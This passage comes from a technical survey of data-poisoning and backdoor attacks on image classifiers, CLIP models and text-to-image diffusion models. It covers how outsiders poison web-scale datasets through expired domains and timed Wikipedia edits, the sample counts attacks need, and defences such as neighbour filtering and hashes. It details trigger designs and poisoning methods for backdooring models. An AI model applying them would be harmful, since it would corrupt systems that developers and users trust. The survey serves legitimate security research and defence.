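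To test this, they fine-tuned the last layer of various networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, including five poisoned ships, and tried to make the networks classify a particular picture of a frog as a ship. The five poisoned pictures made up 1% of the fine-tuning set and 10% of its ships. They crafted the poison on 18 surrogate models of six designs. The victim networks used the same six designs with different weights, plus two designs not found among the surrogates. The convex polytope attack succeeded in about half or more of its attempts on most victims, while feature collision never succeeded in more than half.

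The attack could still transfer when the surrogates and the victim shared no training images, though both sets came from CIFAR-10. When the victim was trained end to end, the attack almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target in several layers of the network at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time on victims whose design was among the surrogates, but seldom on GoogLeNet, whose design was unlike any of the surrogates in that experiment.

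MetaPoison drops the idea of specifying where the poison's features should lie. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, optimise what the attacker actually wants, which is a wrong answer from the trained model. For a set of poisoned pictures X, let θ(X) be the weights that the victim's training would produce. The attacker chooses X to minimise

L(t, y; θ(X))

Here y is the wrong label that the attacker wants for target t, and L measures how far the trained model is from giving it. Solving this exactly would mean repeating the victim's entire training after every small change to a pixel. Huang and colleagues instead look only two training steps ahead and adjust the pictures so that those steps move the model towards y. They average the result over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training and regularly restart the surrogates from random weights, because otherwise the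 poison works on one particular network and fails on others.

This attack reached 100% success in the fine-tuning test that Shafahi and colleagues used, with about 25 poisoned pictures among 50,000 (0.05%) and no overlay. It also worked on networks trained from scratch, where feature collision failed at every poisoning rate tested. With 500 poisoned pictures, or 1% of the set, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The success rate fell steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, though a single perturbed picture of a dog occasionally worked on one network.

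Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design or settings. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, over 15% of attacks succeeded. This is an unusually realistic test against an unknown model, but it covered only ten target birds, with two models trained for each. The researchers also trained their surrogate models on CIFAR-10, the same data the victim used, an advantage that a stranger on the web would lack.

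The 500 poisoned pictures were 1% of the data, but they all came from one class, either dogs or frogs, and made up 10% of that class. In a balanced set with 1,000 classes, poisoning every picture in one class would poison only 0.1% of the data. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried poisoning 10% of the whole set, spread across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the target bird received the attacker's chosen label 40–50% of the time.

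### Why a trigger on a correctly labelled picture fails

A backdoor has a broader effect than these attacks because its trigger works on many inputs, which the attacker needn't choose in advance. BadNets and the sunglasses attack used mislabelled images to achieve this. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried to create backdoors with correctly labelled images.

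"Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks" first shows how easily mislabelled poison can be detected. In its experiment, a classifier trained on 1,024 clean pictures was used to rank a CIFAR-10 training set containing 100 poisoned samples, starting with the least plausible labels. Someone who looked at the first 300 of the 50,000 pictures would have found about 20 of the poisoned ones.

The simplest clean-label backdoor attack stamps the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. For the class "bird", the attacker adds a small pattern to pictures of birds and leaves their labels alone. This hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the chosen class, the backdoor succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

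The failure occurs because a network changes its weights most in response to pictures it gets wrong. A stamped bird still has wings and a beak, which are enough to predict the label, so learning the pattern does little to reduce the network's error. In BadNets, by contrast, only the sticker predicts the label when a stop sign is labelled as a speed limit.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In one version, they used an image generator to blend each bird slightly towards another class. In the other, they added a small perturbation that made a separate, already trained model more likely to misclassify the bird. They limited both changes so that the pictures they inspected still matched their labels.

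The perturbation worked better than blending, possibly because blending only blurs the picture. From a blurred bird, the network learns to use the trigger when few other features are visible, but at test time the trigger has to override a clear picture of something else. A perturbed bird contains features of another class, so the network learns to use the trigger to classify it as a bird despite those features. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation: adding a little noise to the stamped pictures strengthened the backdoor, while adding a lot weakened it.

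With 75 perturbed pictures, or 1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set, the backdoor worked more than half the time for half of the classes. At the end of training, the network still had trouble with those pictures without the trigger, which confirms that it had learned the trigger and not the bird.

Turner and colleagues then made the attack more practical. Developers usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Putting the pattern in all four corners solved this. They also used a faint pattern in the training pictures and the full-strength pattern at test time. This version needed at least 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. Whenever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked almost always.

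In the same paper, Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack, wrong labels included, and it was already very effective with 75 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, or 0.15%. Shan and colleagues, though, cited BadNets in 2023 as evidence for a minimum of 5%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in text and used the same remedy in *KALLIMA*, which plants backdoors in classifiers that judge, for instance, whether a film review is positive. Adding a rare word such as "bb" to positive reviews is a weak attack, because the model can already predict the label from the other words. So before adding the rare word, they replaced important words with less typical ones, changing "gets the tone just right" to "gets the hue just correct". The review still reads as praise, but its wording predicts the label less well, so the model relies more on the rare word. With this change, one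 rare-word backdoor worked 98.79% of the time, which they reported as 42.58% higher than without it.

### Results under ordinary training conditions

These success rates come from different networks, datasets and training settings. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested the attacks under the same conditions. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote both this paper and three that proposed attacks: *Poison Frogs*, the convex polytope paper and *MetaPoison*.

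The comparison included the hidden-trigger backdoor, a 2019 method by Saha and others that combines feature collision with a trigger. The attacker perturbs correctly labelled pictures until their features match those of pictures with the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created each attack's original test, using 100 trials with randomly chosen pictures and classes, and then changed one condition at a time. When the victim trained on cropped and mirrored copies, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and the convex polytope attack's from 88% to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate could be as low as 18% on ResNet-18, a more common network than the one in the original test. All three attacks fell below 20% when the victim's network had a different design from the one used to craft the poisoned images.

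The attacks without a trigger also depended on the exact target picture. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target was mirrored left to right. This largely rules out attacks on physical objects, because an attacker who wants a camera to overlook her car doesn't know which picture the camera will take.

They also questioned how clean the poisoned images looked. Their re-creation of feature collision made a cat unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack covered an airplane in noise. For their benchmark, they therefore allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In the CIFAR-10 part, they poisoned 1% of the images: 25 of 2,500 for transfer learning and 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

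| Attack | Original test, re-created | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | not run | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
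| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Bullseye Polytope, from 2020, refines the convex polytope attack. Witches' Brew, from the same year, crafts pictures that push the weights in the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would. Both did better on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and somewhat larger pictures. Against networks trained from scratch on that set, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of attempts and Witches' Brew in 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods pose no practical threat but some recent ones justify concern.

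The benchmark's setup puts the label-consistent backdoor at a disadvantage. The rules required the trigger in the training images to be as faint as every other change, and the victim models trained on cropped and mirrored images. Turner and colleagues had already found that a trigger in one corner fails under such training, and had fixed this by using four copies of the trigger. The 1% score is therefore weak evidence against their improved version.

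The comparison does not include MetaPoison. Its tests on models trained from scratch also used a 1% poisoning rate and limited changes to 8 per pixel, but MetaPoison could also shift colours, and most of the tests did not use cropping and mirroring. When Huang and colleagues added these, success dropped somewhat but not drastically.

Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images grew with it. Success rates followed no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or the convex polytope attack did better depended on the size of the dataset. They conclude that attacks tested on datasets of different sizes cannot be compared by poisoning rate alone. This limitation applies to the 5% and 20% rates that Shan and colleagues cited.

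### Checking a picture's neighbours

A feature collision also helps the defender, because the poisoned frog looks like a frog but its features lie among those of airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to filter the training data. For every training picture, the defender finds the k pictures with the most similar features and discards the picture if the most common label among them differs from its own.

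The choice of k matters because poisoned pictures can be neighbours of one another. If an attacker has put 50 poisoned frogs around one airplane and the defender checks only ten neighbours, the poisoned frogs may outnumber the airplanes among those ten. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of more than twice the number of poisoned pictures. The defender doesn't know that number, but a high guess is enough.

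They tested the filter on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons in CIFAR-10, with k set to 5,000. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned pictures and 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks then worked. A simpler filter that discards the pictures farthest from the centre of their class removed only 395 of the poisoned pictures. Against the convex polytope attack, the neighbour filter removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean pictures.

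The result depends on trustworthy features, which Peri and colleagues computed with a network trained only on clean data. Developers who fine-tune a trusted network already have one, but developers who train from scratch on scraped images would have to get one elsewhere.

The filter also relies on the poison lying among pictures of another class. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features of a successful MetaPoison attack, the poisoned pictures neither collided with the target nor lay among other pictures of its class. The researchers suggest that neighbour checks may work less well against such poison. Trigger reconstruction, a different kind of defence, also missed Narcissus, a backdoor attack with correct labels, in the 2025 tests by Abad and colleagues.

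Feature collision is still in use. In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply it to speech classifiers, which recognise spoken commands or speakers. They hide a trigger sound in recordings of one class, in a slightly different form each time, and then perturb correctly labelled recordings of the attacker's chosen class until their features match those of the recordings with the trigger. A network trained on the perturbed recordings assigns recordings with the hidden sound to the chosen class. They report high success rates on three datasets and four networks, and resistance to fine-tuning, pruning and spectral signatures.

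Some earlier clean-label backdoor attacks needed the classifier's full gradients, which describe exactly how each change to the input affects the model. This one finds the perturbations without them, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. But its attacker may also influence the training process, not only the data. Deep k-NN would be an obvious defence to try, because the perturbed recordings, like the poisoned frogs, have features of another class.

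## Poisoning image-caption data scraped from the web: cost and sample counts

The attacks on image classifiers in the last two sections start with the poison already in the training set. An insider can put it there, but it is less obvious how an outsider could add pictures to a collection of several hundred million that somebody else selected. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider can do this and what it would cost, and found two routes, one through lists of web addresses and one through Wikipedia.

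### Lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of image files. LAION-5B, a well-known dataset for training image models, lists about five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the curators compiled the list.

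Curators record a fixed list of image addresses and captions, but the image at an address may change before a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits the time between recording and download split-view poisoning, because the curators and the developer see different versions of the dataset.

An attacker can poison a scraped dataset through expired domains. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and control what its URLs return. The dataset still lists those URLs, so every later download includes whatever the new owner has put there.

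This attacker's data-only access lets her replace pictures but not edit captions or add entries to the list. She has an advantage over someone who uploads a new picture and hopes that a curator will collect it, because any check by the curators that pictures matched their captions happened when they built the list. A picture swapped in later escapes that check unless the developer repeats it.

### What the addresses cost

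In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million pictures, 0.71% were on expired domains. The share tended to be higher in older datasets and reached 6.48% in a collection of celebrity faces from 2010.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for no more than 60 dollars a year. A budget of 1,000 dollars would have covered at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 pictures.

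Using a newly released dataset offers little protection. COYO-700M, a list of web addresses for 747 million pictures, came out while the researchers were writing their paper. On the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of the pictures for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some of the domains had lapsed in that time.

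Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison only the copies of a dataset that are downloaded after the purchase. To find out whether people were still downloading the pictures, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures listed on their domains and mostly ignored other addresses there. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Their server returned an error message in place of every picture.

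Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CleanerCLIP* that attackers can't guarantee their samples will end up in a large training set, and that tampering with a pretrained model and distributing it is more realistic. This objection is fair if the attacker only posts images and waits. It is weaker if the attacker controls an address already on the dataset's image list, because anyone who later downloads all the listed images will request the attacker's.

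### Timed snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes instead. For the English edition, these start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is in place when the page is copied remains in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site.

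In 2022 the copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an edit made just before that moment.

They estimated the success of such edits without making any. For each article, they calculated an interval that must contain the moment of copying. An edit counted only if it came before the start of the interval and nobody reverted it before the end. They took the speed of reversions from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history. The estimated share of articles that an attacker could poison is then the average, over all articles, of

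s × (1 − r)

where s is 1 if the edit comes early enough and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the probability that someone reverts it in time. Editing earlier makes s more likely to be 1 but also raises r. With the best compromise between the two, the average was 6.5%.

The 6.5% estimate is a share of Wikipedia articles, and the share of poisoned text would be smaller because an edit may change only one sentence. The estimate is also raised by assuming the best timing in hindsight and by not accounting for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who vandalised thousands of articles in a day. Allowing only one attempt per article lowers it. Carlini and colleagues say that such large rates are unlikely in practice.

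The effect on a model would depend on how much of its training text comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and broader text collection. For the Pile, 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would be about 0.1% of the text. Smaller languages may be more exposed, because 22 of the 35 other editions the researchers examined were easier to poison than the English one, and training sets in those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

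### Hashes, delays and their adoption

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If curators publish the hash of each picture along with its address, the download software can discard every picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops split-view poisoning, as long as the curators computed the hashes before the attack and the software checks them.

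Discarding pictures that no longer match their original hashes shrinks the dataset, because websites also change pictures for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a list of 3.3 million captioned pictures from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or otherwise altered many of the rest. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a different picture with the same hash.

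After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added hashes of their pictures. The hashes are optional for LAION-400M because many users would rather have the additional pictures. The researchers also added an optional check to the download program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none.

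Later datasets have only partly adopted protections against substituted pictures. In 2024 LAION reissued its largest collection as Re-LAION-5B, still as a list of links (5.5 billion of them), after removing links to suspected images of child abuse. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the list includes a hash of each image file. If so, this improves on the original, whose hashes covered only the text of the address and caption. It helps only developers whose software checks the hashes, though, and publishing them doesn't show that anyone does. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing its own copies of the pictures, which is easier with works in the public domain. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that its makers distribute only as web addresses. Its download program guards against dead links and incomplete files,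 which are different problems from a substituted picture.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles into each snapshot in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. Doing this over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. A day is long enough for editors to revert about 90% of the bad edits they eventually catch. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

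### One picture or any picture

Whether 41,000 pictures are enough to do damage depends on the model and the attack. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured this for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they don't. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's.

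Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who can change only the training data but controls both pictures and captions. In the targeted attack, she wants the model to misclassify one particular picture, for example as a basketball. She adds several copies of it to the training data, each with a different caption that mentions basketball. The captions have to vary because training can fit a wrong pair by changing the model's representation of either the picture or the caption. With many captions and one picture, it is easier to change the picture's representation, as the attacker intends.

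Poisoning three of the three million image-caption pairs in CC3M, or 0.0001%, made the attack work 40% of the time.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a small chequered patch to many different pictures and gives them captions that mention the target class. The patch covers less than 1% of each picture. The aim is for the trained model to assign any picture with the patch to that class. The attack reached a 50% success rate with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the same dataset.

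The backdoor probably needed about a hundred times as many samples because it has to work on pictures that the model has never seen. In the targeted attack, the model later misclassifies the same picture it was trained on, so it only has to memorise that picture. A patch has to override whatever else a new picture shows. The model learns to rely on the patch only if the poisoned pictures are varied enough to have little else in common. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attacks from 2017 show the same pattern. They used five copies to target a single photograph and 57 samples for a pair of sunglasses that anyone could wear.

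Low poisoning rates are not unique to CLIP. Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed, but their own attack is dirty-label. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) makes the broader claim that 0.01% is much lower than the rate for supervised learning (training on labelled examples), although the sunglasses backdoor also needed only about 0.01% in an ordinary classifier.

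### The number of samples and the rate

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the training set. Measuring success rates directly took a lot of compute because each backdoor required training a new model, so they instead measured how similar the model's representations of different pictures were when the pictures contained the patch. This similarity averaged 0.78 in a successfully backdoored model, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs of pictures.

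With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or three million, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed strong in training sets of up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. The number of poisoned samples thus mattered more than the rate once there were enough of them, but with fewer, clean data could still dilute the poison. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

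The success of the targeted attack does not seem to depend only on the number of poisoned pairs. On a second dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time, half the success rate of three pairs in the smaller dataset. The second dataset came from a different source, however, so its size may not explain the difference.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that concentrates on the captions. Earlier attackers had mostly reused existing captions that mentioned the target class. Many of these also describe a background that suits some other class, and for over half of the classes tested, a collection of a million captions contained fewer than 30 usable ones. Yao and colleagues therefore select captions whose background suits the target class and use a text generator to write more. They use OpenAI's published CLIP as a surrogate model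 for this, then attack CLIP models of a different design.

The victim models were trained on one million image-caption pairs, and the attack targeted 24 images. With 35 poisoned captions per target, it succeeded for 23 of the 24 on data from CC3M, compared with 15 for an earlier method. On noisier data from another collection, it succeeded for 22. In both cases, success levelled off at about 35 poisoned samples per target.

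The plateau alone doesn't show whether the number of poisoned samples or the poisoning rate matters, because both training sets had a million pairs and 35 samples were the same share of each. In a more informative test, Yao and colleagues kept the rate fixed and varied the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned samples grew with it. Success rose quickly as the number increased and then flattened out, whereas it should have stayed roughly level if only the rate mattered. Together with Carlini and Terzis's test, in which the number stayed fixed and the rate fell, this is fairly strong evidence that the attacker needs a minimum number of samples. Souly and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models with about 250 documents.

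The table compares the main results. Its fourth row comes from an experiment on LAION-400M by Carlini and colleagues, which the next part describes.

| What the model misclassifies | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen picture | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| One chosen picture | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Any picture with a patch | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
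| One chosen picture, captions unchanged | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| One chosen picture, generated captions | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 96% |

In the rows about one chosen picture, the counts and rates are per target. The rows also differ in model, data and training, so they don't give a formula for how many samples an attacker would need.

Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by text. When a search query for pictures contains a rare word or a certain polite sentence, the poisoned model returns boats. Depending on the trigger and the dataset, they needed between 50 and 250 poisoned samples to pass 80% on their looser measures of success, which accept a match among the first five or ten results. This is again more than the 35 samples needed for the single-picture attack, though the measures differ. Against three defences designed for CLIP, the single-picture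 attack still worked in roughly 64% to 75% of cases on CC3M.

### From a bought domain to a working attack

Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M after replacing some of the pictures in their own copy. They replaced only pictures hosted on domains that were for sale, and they left the captions unchanged. To make the model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions contained "apple" with that picture. This worked for six of ten target pictures. In a second test, they used the same method to make the model represent harmless pictures as similar to sexual or otherwise unsafe content, so that Stable Diffusion's safety filter would block them. This worked for nine of ten pictures.

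The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to control captions, but attacking a particular target requires images whose captions mention the right subject. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 dollars to get them. The 60-dollar figure covers the cheapest images regardless of their captions, so it isn't the price of a targeted attack. The researchers also picked classes that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, so a rarer class might cost more or be impossible to target.

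All 20 attacks were tested on a single model, so its training data contained up to 20,000 poisoned pictures. Testing one model gives little evidence of how much success varies between training runs. The experiment also didn't include a patch backdoor, so the figure of 300 samples comes only from the much smaller CC3M dataset.

A company that trains a commercial model may never download the poisoned pictures, because it may have its own collection or a copy made before the attacker bought the domains. The researchers logged downloads but did not establish what anyone trained on them. Companies may also remove duplicates, and 1,000 copies of one picture would be obvious candidates. Carlini and Terzis argue that an attacker can get past such filters by varying the copies slightly, because developers designed the filters to tidy data, not to stop an adversary. Neither they nor Carlini and colleagues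 tested a complete commercial pipeline.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. In CC3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and returned different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million pictures had changed since the original release, too many to inspect, so they checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious.

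Many image generators use CLIP's text network, or a similar one, to interpret prompts. Yao and colleagues tried their sentence trigger in CLIPDraw, a program that draws pictures under the guidance of CLIP. Given the prompt "a photo of a cat" followed by the trigger, CLIPDraw used the backdoored model to produce a drawing resembling a boat. This was a preliminary check with one prompt, and CLIPDraw is not a diffusion model.

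## Backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models

Shan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that earlier backdoors in diffusion models assumed an attacker who could change the denoising steps or the training loss. Four attacks published between November 2022 and May 2023 explain this view. In each, the attacker controls more than the training images and captions, but the attacks tamper with different parts of the system. The paper on the last attack also contains evidence that the extra control is not always necessary.

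### The ordinary loss

To write out the denoising loss, let z be the compressed image, y its caption, and c = T(y) the output of the text encoder T. The training program draws random noise ε and a step number t, then mixes image and noise:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so zₜ ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The network εθ receives zₜ, t and c, and predicts the noise. The loss is the average, over all pairs, steps and draws of noise, of

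‖εθ(zₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

An attacker with data-only access can choose some of the images and captions, but whoever trains the model controls the mixing formula, the loss, the text encoder and the network's weights.

### Triggers in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduces BadDiffusion, an attack that changes the formula for mixing noise into images during training. It targets models that generate pictures without a prompt, in this case small CIFAR-10 pictures or celebrity faces. The attacker adds a trigger image, such as a stop sign or a pair of glasses, to the noise from which generation starts. The model then produces one fixed target image, such as a hat or a cat.

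Clean samples go through training as usual. For a poisoned sample, the program mixes the target image h, the noise, and a training picture r with the trigger pasted on.

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · h + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

When ᾱₜ is 0.25, for example, the mixture contains half of the hat image h, half of the trigger image r and 0.87 of the noise. By the last step, only r and noise remain. The loss also changes for these samples, so that the network has to predict the noise plus a multiple of r. During generation, it therefore removes the trigger along with the noise and produces the hat. An outsider who uploads pictures can't achieve this, because an unmodified training program never mixes in r.

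Chou and colleagues assume that the user outsources training to the attacker or downloads a model the attacker has published. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5%, or 2,500 images, was enough for most combinations of trigger and target, and on the faces, 20% was enough. They measure success by how closely the output matches the target image, pixel by pixel, so they give no success rate. They also found a defence by accident. Forcing pixel values to stay within their normal range at every step of generation disabled the backdoor and left ordinary images about as good as before. They warn that a more advanced attack could probably get around it.

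For poisoned samples, *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) replaces the noise ε with γε + (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the trigger image, Hello Kitty, and γ is 0.6. The noise then contains a faint picture of Hello Kitty. A second version puts a white square in one corner of the noise. The target can be a single image, as in BadDiffusion, or a class of images.

When the target class was horses, the attacker didn't have to add any pictures, because CIFAR-10 already contains horses. The altered program processed them with both ordinary noise and the trigger noise. A poisoning rate is therefore not very informative about this attack. A classifier recognised a horse in 90.1% of the images generated from the Hello Kitty noise and 79.3% of those generated from the white square, compared with 90.0% of genuine test pictures of horses. When the target was a handwritten 8, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain, the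 attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also use their own generation procedure to activate the backdoor, which corrects for the trigger at every step. The attacker therefore needs some control over image generation as well as training. *TEMPO-Diffusion* dismisses this type of attack as impractical on a victim's own machine. Neither BadDiffusion nor TrojDiff, as tested here, involves a prompt, so their results provide little evidence about what a user's text could activate.

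### A doctored text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion but not its image generator. In their illustration, replacing a Latin "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter makes a prompt about boats on a lake produce pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

The attacker starts with two copies of the published encoder, freezes one (T) and trains the other (T̃) to minimise

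d(T(w), T̃(w)) + β · d(T(target prompt), T̃(v with trigger))

Here w and v are prompts, and d is small when two encodings are similar. The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The second makes the encoding of any prompt containing the trigger similar to that of the attacker's target prompt. The attack does not use the denoising loss, and the image generator works as its developers intended but receives a misleading encoding of the prompt.

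This attacker needs the trained encoder and a collection of English prompts, but no images and no knowledge of the system the victim will use the encoder in. During training, the program creates poisoned prompts by inserting the trigger into clean ones. The attack's success stopped improving at 3,200 poisoned prompts. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes on a single GPU.

Struppek and colleagues report similarity scores instead of a plain success rate because, they argue, the attack's result is a matter of degree. With 32 backdoors in one encoder, each trigger still produced images close to its target prompt. The images sometimes kept traces of the original prompt, and removing them sometimes required changing more than one letter. An online tool that suggests better wording for prompts could insert the trigger. A filter that looks for non-Latin letters would catch the Cyrillic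 "o" but would probably miss emoji or acronyms, which can also serve as triggers.

The trigger can also be an ordinary word. One altered encoder attached extra attributes to the word "male", which would affect anyone who typed it. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore get an effect similar to prompt-specific poisoning without poisoning any images.

A backdoored encoder could also distort prompts that don't contain the trigger. The authors tested for this by using the encoder to classify ImageNet pictures, a task on which the original scored 69.8%. Accuracy fell slightly as they added backdoors that replace the whole prompt, and stayed the same for those that only add an attribute, such as a black-and-white style. These averages suggest that typical prompts are little affected, but averages can hide a strong distortion of a few words, as the next attack shows.

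### BadT2I: a changed loss, and what happens without the change

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe BadT2I, an attack on the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise. Its trigger is a zero-width space, a character that a computer reads but a person can't see. One motive they suggest is to get a model to produce pornographic images from text that would pass a filter.

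The attack has three versions, which put a fixed picture in the corner of the output, replace one object with another, or impose a style. All three use a loss of the form

λ · (backdoor loss) + (1 − λ) · (regularisation loss)

with λ set to 0.5. The regularisation loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on clean pairs and penalises any difference, which keeps ordinary images good.

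To make the model generate cats when prompted for dogs, the attacker takes a picture of a cat, changes "cat" to "dog" in the caption and adds the trigger. The attacker then trains the model to predict the same noise from this altered caption as a frozen copy of the model predicts from the true one. The backdoored model seemed to learn the concept and not just the word, since "puppy" with the trigger produced a kitten although "puppy" never appeared in the training captions.

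| Version | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture in the corner | Three different pictures | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| Object | Dog to cat | 65.8% |
| Object | Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% |
| Style | Black and white, watercolour or oil | 60.1% to 75.7% |

The object version used only 500 image-caption pairs, 250 for each object. The attacker also ran the fine-tuning, which lasted 8,000 steps with 16 pairs in each, so the model saw every pair about 250 times. A stranger could plausibly post 500 pairs online, but couldn't control how often a model trained on web data saw them, or how many millions of other pictures it saw in between.

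The paper's title describes its method as data poisoning, which is nearly accurate for the attack that puts a picture in the corner of the image. That attack's backdoor loss is the ordinary denoising loss, applied to images with the picture pasted in and captions with the trigger. Only the regularisation loss is new. Zhai and colleagues also trained a model without it, using a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs in the usual way. The model still learned the backdoor, and learned it better at higher poisoning rates, but it reproduced the picture less accurately than with the regularisation loss, and its ordinary images were worse. The researchers still chose the dataset and the length of the fine-tuning themselves.

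Poisoning without the regularisation loss had another drawback when the trigger consisted of common words. With "I love diffusion" as the trigger, the corner picture also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. The researchers fixed this by adding captions with parts of the trigger to the clean half of the training. Without the fix, a user who typed one of the trigger words could have noticed the backdoor by accident, which is one reason to prefer rare characters as triggers.

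### Poisoning only the images and captions

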